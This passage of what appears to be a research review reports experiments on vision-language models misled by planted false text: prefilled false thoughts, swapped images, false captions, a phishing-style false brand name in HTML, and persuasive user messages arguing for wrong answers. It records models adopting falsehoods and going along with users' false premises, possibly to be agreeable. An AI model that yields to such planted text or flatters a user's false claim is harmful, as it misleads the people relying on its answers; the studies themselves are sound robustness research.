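| Neutral sentence | 84.8% | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| True sentence | 94.4% | 82.0% | 89.9% |
| False sentence | 43.4% | 61.1% | 73.5% |
| **Capable set** | | | |
| Still correct with neutral sentence | 94.3% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Recovery rate with false sentence | 49.8% | 69.1% | 77.6% |
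| Adoption rate with false sentence | 46.0% | 19.8% | 14.3% |

The effect is clearest on photographs. On the capable set, accuracy is 49.8% with a false sentence, compared with 94.3% with a neutral one. Nearly all the wrong answers are the ones the false sentence implies. Nine of the ten models recover on fewer than 65% of their questions, so the low average isn't due to a few weak models.

On charts and mathematics, even a true sentence lowers average accuracy by about five points. InternVL3.5-8B, for instance, falls from 96.4% to 78.2% on mathematics. Perhaps a model that is given one fact at the start reads the rest of the problem less thoroughly, but this is a guess. A false sentence lowers accuracy by 26 points on charts and 22 on mathematics, and about five points of each drop can't be attributed to the sentence being false. The recovery rates largely avoid this problem because the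 capable set leaves out questions that the model gets wrong after a true sentence.

### Does certainty protect a model?

Lyu and colleagues tested whether models follow an inserted false statement only when they are unsure of what they see. For 500 of the photograph questions, they recorded the probability each model gave the correct answer with nothing inserted. On questions where that probability was at least 99%, average recovery was 47.5%.

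That is close to the 46.0% average recovery over the whole capable set on the same 500 questions, so near-certainty made almost no difference. The overall 49.8% is slightly higher, but it isn't a fair comparison because it isn't limited to those questions. The numbers for individual models are less reliable because some models were rarely so certain. Kimi-VL contributed only 25 questions, compared with 322 for Gemma-4-26B.

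The 99% is the probability of the final answer, which comes after the model's own reasoning. If reasoning raises confidence as much as it seems to in the models that Zhao and colleagues tested, the figure may overstate how clearly the model recognized the object. A second check avoids this problem by using only the 544 photograph questions that all ten models answer correctly unaided. Average recovery on these questions was 56.5%, higher than on the whole set but still far below the roughly 94% with a neutral sentence.

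Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, found that the probability a model normally gave the correct option helped predict whether it would be right under Wrong-Think. The AUROC, which is the chance that this probability is higher for a randomly chosen question the model gets right than for one it gets wrong, ranged from 0.61 for VLAA-Thinker to 0.95 for SpaceR (0.5 is no better than a coin toss). The two findings may be compatible, because Lyu and colleagues had removed questions that a model gets wrong even without the false sentence. If Zhao and colleagues included such questions, low confidence would predict failure on them simply because the model already got them wrong.

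### Replacing the image with text

Models may rely on whatever is already in their thinking, whether or not the question comes with an image. To test this, Lyu and colleagues replaced each image with text that supplied the evidence, using a scene description for photographs, a data table for charts, and the original wording of the problem for mathematics. They kept the question and the false sentence the same, and compared recovery only on questions that a model could answer both from the image and from the text.

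| | Recovery from image | Recovery from text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 50.1% | 85.7% | +35.5 points |
| Charts | 69.5% | 78.7% | +9.2 points |
| Mathematics | 78.2% | 86.9% | +8.6 points |

On photographs, nine of the ten models recovered significantly more often with text than with images. Kimi-VL went from 20% to 88% and Qwen3.5-9B from 40% to 95%. A general habit of trusting earlier text would have hurt recovery in both conditions, so it can explain the 14% of failures that remain with text but not most of the 50% with images. The comparison therefore separates checking a claim against a picture from being willing to reject the claim at all.

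For example, in one question about a skateboarding boy, the inserted sentence was a false claim that his hair was long. Given the photograph, InternVL3.5-8B immediately answered "long". Given the description instead, it wrote "Wait, the evidence says 'short-haired blond skateboarder'" and corrected itself. Qwen3.6-35B, the only model that did significantly worse with text on both photographs and charts, did the opposite. It located the boy's head in the photograph and examined the length of his hair, but with the description it stopped thinking right after the false sentence.

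In both cases the model got the answer right when it wrote more. Reasoning VLMs may therefore miss false statements because they think less about images than about text, even when they could easily read the relevant fact from the picture. Lyu and colleagues didn't rule out this explanation. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) compared models' responses to the same problems shown as text and as images, and found that on grade-school mathematics Qwen3-VL-8B wrote 617 characters on average for text and only 32 for images. The difference in length is probably smaller in models trained to reason at length, since a 32-character response contains hardly any reasoning. Comparing the length of the thinking in the two conditions would help to settle this.

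### Is the text just plainer than the image?

A more serious objection is that the description removes the hardest step, which is recognising what the image shows. The model only has to compare the words "black shorts" and "blue shorts", whereas with a photograph it would first have to find the shorts and identify their colour.

The group took some precautions against this. The descriptions were prepared without reference to the questions, so they mention the relevant fact among many others. The description of the tennis player in black shorts also includes a blue racket grip, blue netting and a dark blue windscreen, which gives the false colour plenty of support. Sometimes, however, a description left out the fact that the question asked about, and the group appended a clause to supply it. They recorded these repairs for 500 questions, and the advantage of text over images was much larger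 where they had made one:

- **110 repaired descriptions:** 48.7 points
- **390 descriptions that already contained the fact:** 30.5 points

Plain wording therefore seems to help, although the two groups of questions may differ in other ways. A describer is more likely to leave out something small or hard to see, which would also be harder to check in the photograph. Either way, the gap doesn't depend on the repairs. It also remains at 30.6 points on the 544 questions that every model answers correctly from the photograph, so the models can name the colour when nothing distracts them.

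But even an unrepaired description expresses the fact in words. The mathematics problems are a stricter test because the page image and the text have identical wording. On these problems, the advantage of text shrinks to an average of 8.6 points, mostly because of MiMo-VL-7B (29.5 points) and ERNIE-4.5-VL (25.9). The other eight models average 3.8 points, and three of them show practically no difference.

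The gap shrinks in mathematics partly because models recover from images more often there and have less to gain from text. Giving the evidence as text removes about 71% of the failures seen with images on photographs and 40% in mathematics, which is still a considerable difference. The objection is therefore partly right, and the 35-point gap shouldn't be read as the harm done by receiving evidence as pixels. For most of these models, that harm looks small when the pixels spell out words. They are bad at turning something they see into a statement of their own when they have already been given a false statement about it.

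Mathematics isn't a perfect control either, because a false number in a problem can produce an odd result that reveals the error, whereas blue shorts are as plausible as black ones. A cleaner test would keep the photographs and vary how directly the text states the fact, for example by giving colour values instead of colour names.

### What is artificial about a prefilled sentence

Researchers can test whether a false description causes wrong answers by prefilling it at the start of the model's thinking. Ordinary transcripts can't show this, because when a model misdescribes an image and then answers wrongly, the description may have caused the error or the image may have been too hard to read. With prefilling, only the prefilled sentence differs from the control condition.

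The drawback is that the model has to continue from a sentence it would rarely have written itself. A recovery rate of 50% may also overestimate how often a VLM would recover from its own mistakes, as with the text-only models that Phan and colleagues tested, because the VLM's own mistakes will mostly concern images it finds hard to read.

Some reliance on earlier text is reasonable, because a model's first statement about a photograph is usually correct and building on it saves effort. The experiments break the usual match between the image and the model's text, then count the resulting reliance as a failure. But that reliance is hard to justify for the easy photographs, because all ten models could identify the right answer and checking the image once would have shown that the statement was false.

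It's also unclear whether a model treats a prefilled sentence as its own thought. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the inserted text claims that a boat is far from some potted plants. Vision-R1 objects, decides that the two are next to each other, and then wonders whether there is "a mistake in the image" or whether "the initial part was a mistake". It seems to treat the sentence as part of a description it was given. A single transcript can't establish how common this is, but it weakens the idea that prefilling measures only a model's trust in its own reasoning. Lyu and colleagues found that recovery usually fell further when the same false claim began with "Looking at the image", which sounds more like a model reporting what it sees.

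Both experiments put the false statement at the beginning, before the model has written anything about the image, but a model's own visual errors can arise much later. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) examined cases in which multimodal models reached the right answer and then reasoned their way to a wrong one, sometimes misreading or inventing visual details along the way. By that point, a model's context contains its own correct observations as well as the false one, and a test that inserts the error in the first sentence can't show which the model would rely on.

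## Errors later in the reasoning and errors models make themselves

Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, tested what happens when a false detail comes after correct observations. Their method, the LogicGraph Perturbation Protocol, takes written reasoning about a video and changes one detail in the first, second or third step. It works like this:

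1. The group started with 590 questions from STAR, a dataset about short real-world video clips. The questions ask what a person could do in a situation or will probably do next. They removed the answer options, so that models couldn't work by elimination, and kept 100 questions for which the reasoning agreed with both its final answer and the correct one.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, cut repetition from the reasoning, divided it into steps and listed the entities, attributes and relations in each step. A relation might be the position of one object relative to another.
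3. GPT-4o proposed false substitutes for one of these details. They had to suit the text but contradict the video.
4. The group inserted the substitute to which the model under test gave the best probability score.
5. The model continued the altered reasoning and answered the question.

The chosen substitute $c^*$ is the one with the highest average of two scores among the candidates $C$:

$$c^* = \underset{c \in C}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{\text{token}}(c) + P_{\text{sentence}}(c)\right)$$

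$P_{\text{token}}$ is the average log-probability of the substitute's own tokens, and $P_{\text{sentence}}$ is the average for the whole sentence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the video shows a towel. "Blanket" scores −1.0 and its sentence scores −0.6, for an average of −0.8. "Violin" scores −7.0 and its sentence scores −1.4, for an average of −4.2. The group would insert "blanket", which has the higher average.

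Such errors are closer to what a model might write itself than the random wrong options Zhao and colleagues inserted. But two models can get different substitutes for the same question, so their scores aren't strictly comparable.

Five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each wrote three continuations per question. A larger language model sorted the continuations into four outcomes:

- Contamination: the model accepts the false detail, invents a justification for it or becomes confused by it.
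- Passive reflection: the model follows the video and never mentions the false detail.
- Explicit reflection: the model rejects the false detail because the video contradicts it.
- Collapse: the model repeats itself or becomes incoherent.

These are the averages over the five models. Collapse never averaged more than 0.2%.

| False detail | Step | Accuracy | Contamination | Passive reflection | Explicit reflection |
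|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | First | 39.4% | 83.8% | 14.6% | 1.6% |
| Entity | Second | 38.8% | 88.4% | 10.8% | 0.6% |
| Entity | Third | 56.4% | 84.2% | 12.0% | 3.6% |
| Attribute | First | 58.4% | 60.0% | 39.6% | 0.2% |
| Attribute | Second | 65.2% | 64.0% | 35.0% | 0.8% |
| Attribute | Third | 67.2% | 64.8% | 34.2% | 0.8% |
| Relation | First | 47.8% | 78.6% | 20.8% | 0.4% |
| Relation | Second | 56.2% | 71.8% | 26.8% | 1.4% |
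| Relation | Third | 71.4% | 67.0% | 30.4% | 2.6% |

The highest rate of explicit reflection across all models, error types and positions was 7%, for LongVILA-R1-7B with a false entity in the third step. This is compatible with the recovery rate of about 50% that Lyu and colleagues found on photographs, because a model can recover without mentioning the error.

Contamination is a very broad category, though. It includes responses that express uncertainty about which of two objects is in the image, and responses that answer correctly but mention the false object as background. With a false entity in the first step, the models got 39.4% of questions right, but only 16.2% of responses showed either kind of reflection. Many contaminated responses therefore seem to have ended in the right answer, which doesn't fit the claim by Zhu and colleagues that most correct answers came from passive reflection.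 The scoring could explain part of the mismatch, because Zhu and colleagues mention both a majority vote over the three continuations and "pass@3", which normally means one correct attempt out of three is enough.

The group also doesn't report accuracy with the steps left intact, so the table can't show how many points each error cost.

### Why later errors seem to do less harm

Accuracy was higher for errors in the third step than for errors in the first. Zhu and colleagues think this is because the model has more correct text to follow by then, and not because it makes better use of the video. (Studies of text-only models disagree about whether early or late errors do more damage.)

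Earlier correct text doesn't generally stop a model from adopting a false detail. If it did, contamination should fall as accuracy rises, which happened only with relations. With entities, accuracy rose by 17 points between the first and third steps while contamination stayed at 84%. With attributes, both accuracy and contamination rose.

More likely, the earlier text already settles much of the answer. If two correct steps have established that someone is carrying laundry to a cupboard, calling the towel a blanket in the third step may not change the answer about what the person will do next. This is still a version of Zhu and colleagues' explanation, since the correct text produces the right answer. But third steps might also matter less to the answer, whatever comes before them. Running the same continuations without the video would show how much the text settles by itself.

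The effect is also uneven. For entities, accuracy was no higher when the error was in the second step than when it was in the first. Most of the later rise came from two models, LongVILA-R1 (33% to 71%) and InternVL3 (41% to 66%), while Keye-1.5 rose only from 50% to 53%. For attributes, both Keye models did worse when the error was in the third step than in the second. Each figure is based on 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

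Zhu and colleagues also tested whether repetition makes an error stronger. They took questions where the false word appeared exactly twice in the text and removed one mention. Contamination fell in about half of the 20 combinations of model, error type and position, and mostly stayed the same in the others. Explicit reflection hardly changed. Judging by the percentages, each combination had only 11 to 27 questions, so one question can move a figure by 4 to 9 points. A single mention was enough to mislead the models. This is one reason the group's proposed remedy, Active Visual-Context Refinement, both sends the model back to the video and summarises the faulty text.

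### Swapping the image partway through

In the LogicGraph tests, another model wrote the error. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, instead used reasoning that the tested model had written itself. In their method, VisualSwap, the model reasons about an image and reaches an answer. The experimenters then replace the image with a similar one that has a different answer, add a remark in the model's voice that begins "Wait, let me check the figure again", and let the model continue. The model processes the new image from scratch, so traces of the old one remain only in the text.

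The group made 800 image pairs from four benchmarks of mathematical and expert-level questions, using an image generator to edit the details that determine the answer. In one geometry problem, they changed a 60° angle to 50°. Five volunteers each looked at 50 pairs and found the relevant difference in every one.

All 15 models lost accuracy. The table shows the two models the group examined most closely, each in an "Instruct" version and a "Thinking" version trained to reason at length.

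| Accuracy | Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New image alone | 67.5% | 75.8% | 82.8% | 84.4% |
| After the swap | 46.6% | 36.6% | 61.3% | 34.1% |
| Swap where the model re-checks by itself | 34.9% | 35.2% | 53.1% | 35.3% |
| After the swap, with a user's request to re-check | 58.2% | 67.5% | 77.9% | 85.4% |

The Thinking version of the largest model lost about 50 points of accuracy. Shi and colleagues report a loss of 54.6 points, apparently because they calculated it from the model's accuracy on the old image, although they define the baseline as accuracy on the new one.

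The added "Wait" sentence doesn't cause the failure. When the researchers instead swapped the image at a point where the model had made a similar remark itself, accuracy was about the same or lower. The new images aren't too hard either, since the models can answer from them alone. Even with the old reasoning still in place, the largest Thinking model's accuracy returned to 85.4% when the researchers closed its response and added the user message "Check the image again and re-examine." Inserting the markers of a user turn without a message had little effect.

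Even glaring changes to an image often went unmentioned. When the image was replaced with a completely unrelated one, the largest Thinking model noticed in 35.6% of cases, and in 98.3% when a user asked it to re-check. Images don't usually change without notice, so in normal use a model can reasonably rely on what it has already read from one. But a model that relies this heavily on its earlier reading will also have trouble catching a real misreading.

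Whether a model needs to look at the image again depends on what it has already written. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) gives the example of a model that has correctly written that a yellow star is in the lower left quarter of a picture. If the next question is how many green objects are in that quarter, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model needs the image. In VisualSwap, the old reasoning contains everything the model needs, so it can answer without looking at the image.

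Shi and colleagues also varied how much of the old reasoning they kept. On MathVerse, a set of geometry problems, the largest Thinking model scored 96.5% with none of it, 58.5% with the first quarter, 39.0% with half and 22.5% with all of it. In both this test and LogicGraph, the answer tends to follow whatever most of the text supports. This would explain why late errors do less harm in LogicGraph, where they follow correct text, while late swaps do more harm here, where they leave the model with more text that is now wrong.

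### Which part of the old reasoning misleads the model

A complete chain of thought includes the final answer, and the model may just repeat it. In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) checked this with 16 models and the same 800 image pairs. They kept only the pairs where a model could answer correctly from either image alone, and deleted different parts of the old reasoning before the model continued.

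| Old reasoning | New image's answer | Old image's answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 14.3% | 78.8% | 8.4% |
| Other sentences deleted | 15.8% | 77.1% | 8.6% |
| Evidence sentences deleted | 59.5% | 14.6% | 26.5% |

Deleting only the final answer had very little effect. The group measured the effect by subtracting the old answer's average log-probability per token from the new answer's. Deleting the evidence raised this difference by 2.07, which makes the new answer about eight times as likely relative to the old one, per token. Deleting the final answer raised it by 0.07, or about 8%. So the models seem to have derived the old answer again from the observations and calculations in the text, and mostly weren't copying the last line.

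The comparison depends on how the group defined evidence. They counted any sentence containing a number, an equals sign, or a word such as "line", "left", "because" or "so", which would exclude few sentences in a geometry solution. As a control, the group tried to delete an equal length of other text, but there probably wasn't always enough of it.

Fan and colleagues then tested whether a false reading carries over into new questions. They asked the models to double the quantity in question, add one to it or compare it with a threshold. When a model had kept the old answer, it used the old quantity in 54.1% of these follow-ups, against 8.8% for the same questions without the old reasoning. Models that had corrected themselves almost never went back to the old quantity, but they got fewer follow-ups right, 54.0% against 72.9%. An equally long but uninformative history accounts for only about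 6 of those 19 points, so the old reasoning lowered accuracy even after the model had given the right answer.

### False premises carried through a conversation

Errors can also persist between turns of a conversation. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Snowball*, wrote 4,992 six-turn conversations about images and tested 11 models on 2,000 of them. The user first asks what is in the image, then asks about finer details. In turn 3, the user asks a question that presupposes something false, such as why an object that isn't in the image is running. The user refers to the false detail with a word like "it" in turn 4 and asks for an inference from it in turn 5. In turn 6, the user tells the model to look closely at the image again.

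| Accuracy (%) | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.95 | 38.95 | 46.70 | 51.85 | 49.35 | 77.80 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 65.05 | 37.45 | 61.25 | 59.45 | 65.15 | 76.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.25 | 34.95 | 50.95 | 24.25 | 10.60 | 74.40 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 59.95 | 33.30 | 56.95 | 26.70 | 9.35 | 69.35 |

Gemini and Qwen rejected the false premise in turn 3 about as often as Kimi, but mostly accepted it over the next two turns. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the growing text gradually suppresses visual information, which the model can use again when the user points to the image.

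The recovery in turn 6 matches what Shi and colleagues found with a user's request. The decline before it is harder to interpret because every turn asks a different question. Accuracy drops sharply in turn 2, before the main false premise, perhaps just because fine details are harder. GPT-5 also does better in turn 6 than in turn 1, which recovery alone can't explain. When the group removed turn 1 or turn 2, the same pattern appeared earlier in the conversation, so it doesn't depend on the premise coming third, but this test doesn't show how models would do on the turn 5 question if it came first.

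These errors are also only partly the model's own. The user introduces the false premise and keeps building on it, so a model may go along with it to be agreeable. Lyu and colleagues inserted their statements in the thinking block instead because of this ambiguity.

### Mistakes that nobody planted

Fan and colleagues ran the most direct comparison with ordinary errors. They gave four models the original benchmark questions, without any swap, and collected the ones each model got wrong. Then they asked each model to check again, either with its wrong reasoning still in the context or with that reasoning removed. The image, question and instruction to check were the same in both cases.

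| Share of errors corrected | Wrong reasoning kept | Wrong reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 34.7% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 20.8% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct | 42.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 25.6% | 52.0% |

This matches the planted-error tests in two ways. Wrong text in the context makes a right answer less likely even when the model writes that it will check, and the effect is larger in the Thinking versions, which lost about half of the corrections they could have made, compared with about a third for the Instruct versions.

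Keeping the wrong reasoning lowered accuracy by 18 to 26 points here, compared with 41 to 84 points for the same four models in the image-swap test. In that test, the models had answered every question correctly without the old reasoning, but with it they gave the new image's answer in only 16% to 59% of cases. As with the text-only models, much of the gap probably arises because a model's own errors fall mostly on questions it finds hard. Planted errors therefore exaggerate how many wrong answers removing bad text would prevent in practice, but the drop of 18 to 26 points means the number still isn't small.

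Shi and colleagues also examined questions that a model got wrong before the image swap. The largest Thinking model had 125 such questions. It got 80 of them wrong again on the new image, and made the same mistake in 72 of those 80. Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct repeated its mistake in 95 of 185 cases.

Neither result is specifically about misreading images. In a mathematics problem, the model may have read the diagram correctly and then used the wrong theorem, which looking again wouldn't fix. Tripathy and Krishnan (2026), in *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding*, used a task with much less room for such reasoning errors. Qwen3-VL-4B had to draw a box around a described object, such as "the back of a zebra looking to the left". They drew the model's box on the image in red, asked the model to correct any mistake, and then repeated both steps once. A box counted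 as right if its overlap with the correct one (shared area divided by total area) was at least 0.5.

On 505 test items, the model was right 79.6% of the time with a single attempt and 17.0% of the time after two rounds of checking. The paper's figures suggest that checking caused only part of this drop. The best of the three boxes was right in only 48.7% of cases, and that includes the first box, which the model drew before it had anything to check. So about 31 points of the loss must come from something else, perhaps the unfamiliar prompt.

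The versions that Tripathy and Krishnan trained to correct boxes are a fairer test. After training on worked examples of corrections, the model got the first box right in 79.6% of cases and the last in 64.0%. After further training by reinforcement learning, the figures were 79.4% and 73.9%, so checking still did more harm than good. Picking the best of the three boxes for each image would give 82.0%, but that requires knowing the right answer.

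The models couldn't make that choice themselves. When Tripathy and Krishnan asked them whether a box was correct, their confidence correlated only about 0.22 with the box's quality. Picking the box with the highest confidence gave 72.3% and 76.2%, again worse than keeping the first box.

A last experiment replaced the red box on the image with the correct one during a step meant for checking, while the model's earlier text still described its own box. Average overlap between the model's next box and the correct one barely improved, from 0.63 to 0.64 for the model trained on examples and from 0.67 to 0.68 after reinforcement learning. A deliberately misplaced box lowered the overlap to 0.55 and 0.61 respectively, though the models didn't move their own boxes to the wrong place. The experiment tested only one small model on one task, and the model may have had no indication that the red box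 was now reliable.

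## False captions and other misleading text in the prompt

False text can also reach a model through the prompt, in a caption, the code of a web page or a note in a medical record. Deng, Cao and colleagues (*Words or Vision*, 2025) tested how easily such text overrides an image. They paired each of 5,500 questions about photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and web pages with three texts, one at a time. The matching text contained enough information to answer correctly without the image. The corrupted text was just as relevant but led to a wrong answer. The irrelevant text was a random passage from Wikipedia.

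For the web pages, the model had to name the brand from a screenshot and the page's HTML code. The corrupted code contained a false brand name, a trick phishing sites use to avoid detection. Every text came with a warning that it might contain errors.

The table shows accuracy in percent for six of the ten models, first without added text and then with corrupted text. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

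| | Photographs | Documents | Mathematics | Web page brands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 66.9 → 68.2 | 87.0 → 84.6 | 56.3 → 49.3 | 90.2 → 90.2 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 → 70.8 | 85.0 → 73.6 | 58.9 → 41.2 | 88.7 → 89.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.8 → 51.6 | 69.4 → 38.2 | 52.3 → 23.9 | 88.8 → 84.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 85.5 → 50.8 | 90.5 → 57.5 | 55.4 → 28.9 | 89.7 → 86.5 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 76.3 → 49.3 | 74.0 → 38.4 | 44.9 → 32.9 | 87.4 → 41.4 |
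| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.5 → 28.7 | 53.6 → 10.0 | 35.8 → 19.7 | 78.6 → 55.3 |

Deng and colleagues describe the models as having "blind faith in text", a description that fits LLaVA-NeXT much better than Claude Sonnet. Even Molmo made some use of the photographs, scoring 18.7% from the corrupted text alone and 49.3% when it also had the image.

The group also measured how often a model sides with the text. They took the questions where a model gives one answer from the image alone and another from the text alone, and checked which answer it gives when it has both:

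$$\text{Text preference ratio} = \frac{p_{\text{txt}}}{p_{\text{txt}} + p_{\text{img}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{txt}}$ is the share of questions on which the model keeps its text answer, and $p_{\text{img}}$ is the share on which it keeps its image answer. On photographs, Claude Haiku's ratio was 87% with matching text and 83% with corrupted text, so it favored corrupted text almost as strongly as matching text. The ratio ignores answers that match neither the text answer nor the image answer, which can make a model seem more robust than it is. For example, Qwen2-VL-7B had a ratio of only 29% with corrupted text, but its accuracy fell by 35 points.

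Models followed the text more when they were confident in their answer from the text and unsure of their answer from the image. Text also had more influence when it was relevant to the question and, in the one model tested for order, when it came before the image.

Deng and colleagues suggest that the cause is an imbalance in training data. Suppose a model trains on $N$ text-only examples and $M$ examples with images. Their upper bound on the model's expected loss with images contains the term $\frac{N}{N+M}\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$, and the bound for text alone contains $\frac{M}{N+M}\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ is the error from mixing the two kinds of data. Since $N$ is usually far larger than $M$, the bound is looser for images. The looser bound allows the model to be worse at using images, but an upper bound on average loss doesn't show whether the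 model will follow the text or the image when they disagree.

Later work suggests that the preference for text isn't fixed. In *Mixed Signals*, Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka built five datasets of mismatched images and texts from existing benchmarks. Megagon Labs' summary of that work, *When Vision-language models get conflicting Information, Which Signal Does It Trust?*, reports that whether a model follows the text or the image changes with task complexity.

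### False captions about simple scenes

The Wrong-Caption test by Zhao and colleagues uses much shorter texts. It puts a one-sentence caption before each question that fits a randomly chosen wrong option, such as "This is an image where the cat is to the left of the sofa." Unlike Wrong-Think, the test doesn't require access to the thinking block, so closed models can take the same test as open ones.

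False captions substantially lowered the accuracy of the five open reasoning models on both the spatial benchmarks and the three broader ones. InternVL3-8B and a model finetuned from it also lost accuracy. The closed models (o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro) lost less, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. Zhao and colleagues plot these results but don't give the numbers.

In most of the open models' wrong answers, both the reasoning and the answer agreed with the false caption. When given an "I'm not sure" option, the models chose it for 0.3% to 9.9% of questions with a false caption, about as often as without one.

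A model's normal confidence in the right answer only weakly predicted whether it would resist the caption. The AUROC (0.5 is chance) ranged from 0.64 to 0.73 across the five models, whereas for Wrong-Think it reached 0.95 in SpaceR.

Some closed models reinterpreted the image to fit the caption. One described a cooler as a "bucket", which would make the false caption true. This kind of error is hard to classify as either failing to see the object or ignoring it, because the model found the right object and then changed its description.

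Zhao and colleagues also tested captions on the box-drawing task. They put a sentence such as "This image features an object on the left side of the image" before the request when the object was really on the right. Average overlap with the correct box fell in all seven models:

| Model | Fall in overlap | Boxes that moved in the stated direction |
|---|---|---|
| SenseNova (from InternVL3-8B) | 2% | 26% |
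| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6% | 34% |
| VLAA-Thinker | 6% | 31% |
| Vision-R1 | 13% | 32% |
| InternVL3-8B | 20% | 56% |
| SpaceR | 39% | 57% |
| Video-R1 | 52% | 70% |

Only Video-R1 moved its boxes in the direction the sentence suggested much more often than chance. When asked to find a girl in a pink shirt on the left of a picture, it drew a box over much of the right half. The sentence is true of most pictures, because there is usually some object on each side. It misleads only if the model treats "an object" as the one it was asked to find.

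### Content or extra words?

False captions lower accuracy because of their content, not because they make the prompt longer or change its format. The dummy caption "This is an image." did little harm, and a caption containing the correct answer raised accuracy substantially.

The dummy caption is only four words long, so results with it can't rule out that a longer text would distract the models. Deng and colleagues used longer texts, taken from Wikipedia. On photographs, adding an irrelevant passage lowered LLaVA-NeXT-7B's score only from 79.5% to 79.4% and Qwen2-VL-7B's from 85.5% to 83.7%. Matching text raised both scores above 92%.

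A model that copied every caption would show the same gain from correct captions, but it would fail whenever a caption was false, so that gain isn't evidence of good judgment.

### Which false text does the most damage

Every false caption in these tests points to a particular wrong answer. Le, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpful Text Hurts*, tested whether pointing to a wrong answer matters more than being false. They wrote five kinds of text for 1,000 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets, one of them about videos. The invented examples below assume a photograph of a sunny street and the question "What is the weather like?", with the options sunny, rainy and snowy.

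| Kind of text | True of the image | About the question | Supports | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Yes | Yes | The right option | Sharp shadows fall across the bright pavement. |
| Off-question | Yes | No | No option | A woman is carrying a yellow bag. |
| Contradictory | No | Yes | No option | The photographer is in a windowless room, so no weather is visible. |
| Option-redirecting | No | Yes | One wrong option | Drops bounce off the pavement and people hold up umbrellas. |
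| Irrelevant | No | No | No option | The treaty took effect in the spring. |

The option-redirecting text never names the wrong option, so a model can't reach it just by matching words. The model has to infer "rainy" from the umbrellas, for example. People checked every text, and each option-redirecting text was matched in length to its faithful counterpart.

Six open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Faithful text raised their accuracy. Text supporting a wrong option caused the largest losses across models and datasets, up to 53.1%, and the errors clustered on that option. Contradictory, off-question and irrelevant text typically made much less difference.

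The multiple-choice format may partly explain why contradictory text has a weak effect. If the text supports none of the options, a model that believes the text still has to choose one, and the image is the only evidence for that choice. The same model might repeat the false claim in an open-ended answer. The format also makes accidental errors seem less harmful than planted ones, because a caption from another picture supports a listed wrong option only by chance, while a planted caption does so every time.

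This helps explain why another test found much smaller effects. In *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues added distracting text or images to school science questions from ScienceQA. For example, they put the statement that the Earth is flat before a question about whether an object is scratchy or shiny. The statement is false but irrelevant to the answer.

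Fifteen models took all four versions of the test. Averaging the changes that the group reports for each model gives these results:

| Distraction | Average change in accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Text added as a new hint | −5.1 points | −9.1 to −0.4 |
| Text inserted into an existing hint | −2.5 points | −8.3 to −1.0 |
| Unrelated image added | −1.5 points | −5.9 to +0.6 |
| Image inserted beside the original one | −0.3 points | −4.6 to +6.6 |

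Added text did more harm than added images here, but images did more harm to some models on RealWorldQA, a set of questions about real-world scenes. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell from 67.2% to 62.1% with added text and to 57.0% with an added image. LLaVA's fell from 56.5% to 54.4% with text and to 47.8% with an image. The ScienceQA results may also understate the damage, because some of the models had trained on that dataset and could have learned the answers.

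Liu and colleagues measured how each type of text hint affected VL-Rethinker, a reasoning VLM. Contradictory and misleading hints each lowered its score by about 3 points, ambiguous and irrelevant hints each lowered it by a little over 1 point, and non sequiturs did not lower it. This order is consistent with the idea that relevant falsehoods do the most harm. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the model's overall loss of 5.75 points from added hints, which is larger than the loss for any single type.

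### A user who argues

The false text can also be an argument. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, gave 11 VLMs 2,000 multiple-choice questions about photographs and kept the 920 that every model answered correctly. For each of these, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro write messages arguing for the wrong option in which the models had the most confidence on average.

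The messages use four strategies. In one example, the highest bird in a photograph is in flight, and the user wants the model to say it is sitting. The user can insist that this is "undeniable" (repetition), point to the supposed lack of motion blur (logic), claim to be "a seasoned data scientist" (credibility), or describe the bird's calm (emotion). The messages also state outright that the answer should be the wrong option, not the right one.

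The table shows accuracy after one message. The models did not think before answering, because the group had switched thinking off.

| | Average | Repetition | Logic | Credibility | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.6% | 62.3% | 90.7% | 93.8% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9% | 26.4% | 79.6% | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 64.7% | 75.6% | 45.4% | 58.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 64.4% | 81.8% | 42.6% | 59.1% | 73.9% |
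| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.4% | 59.3% | 10.5% | 16.6% | 23.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.3% | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.7% | 17.5% |
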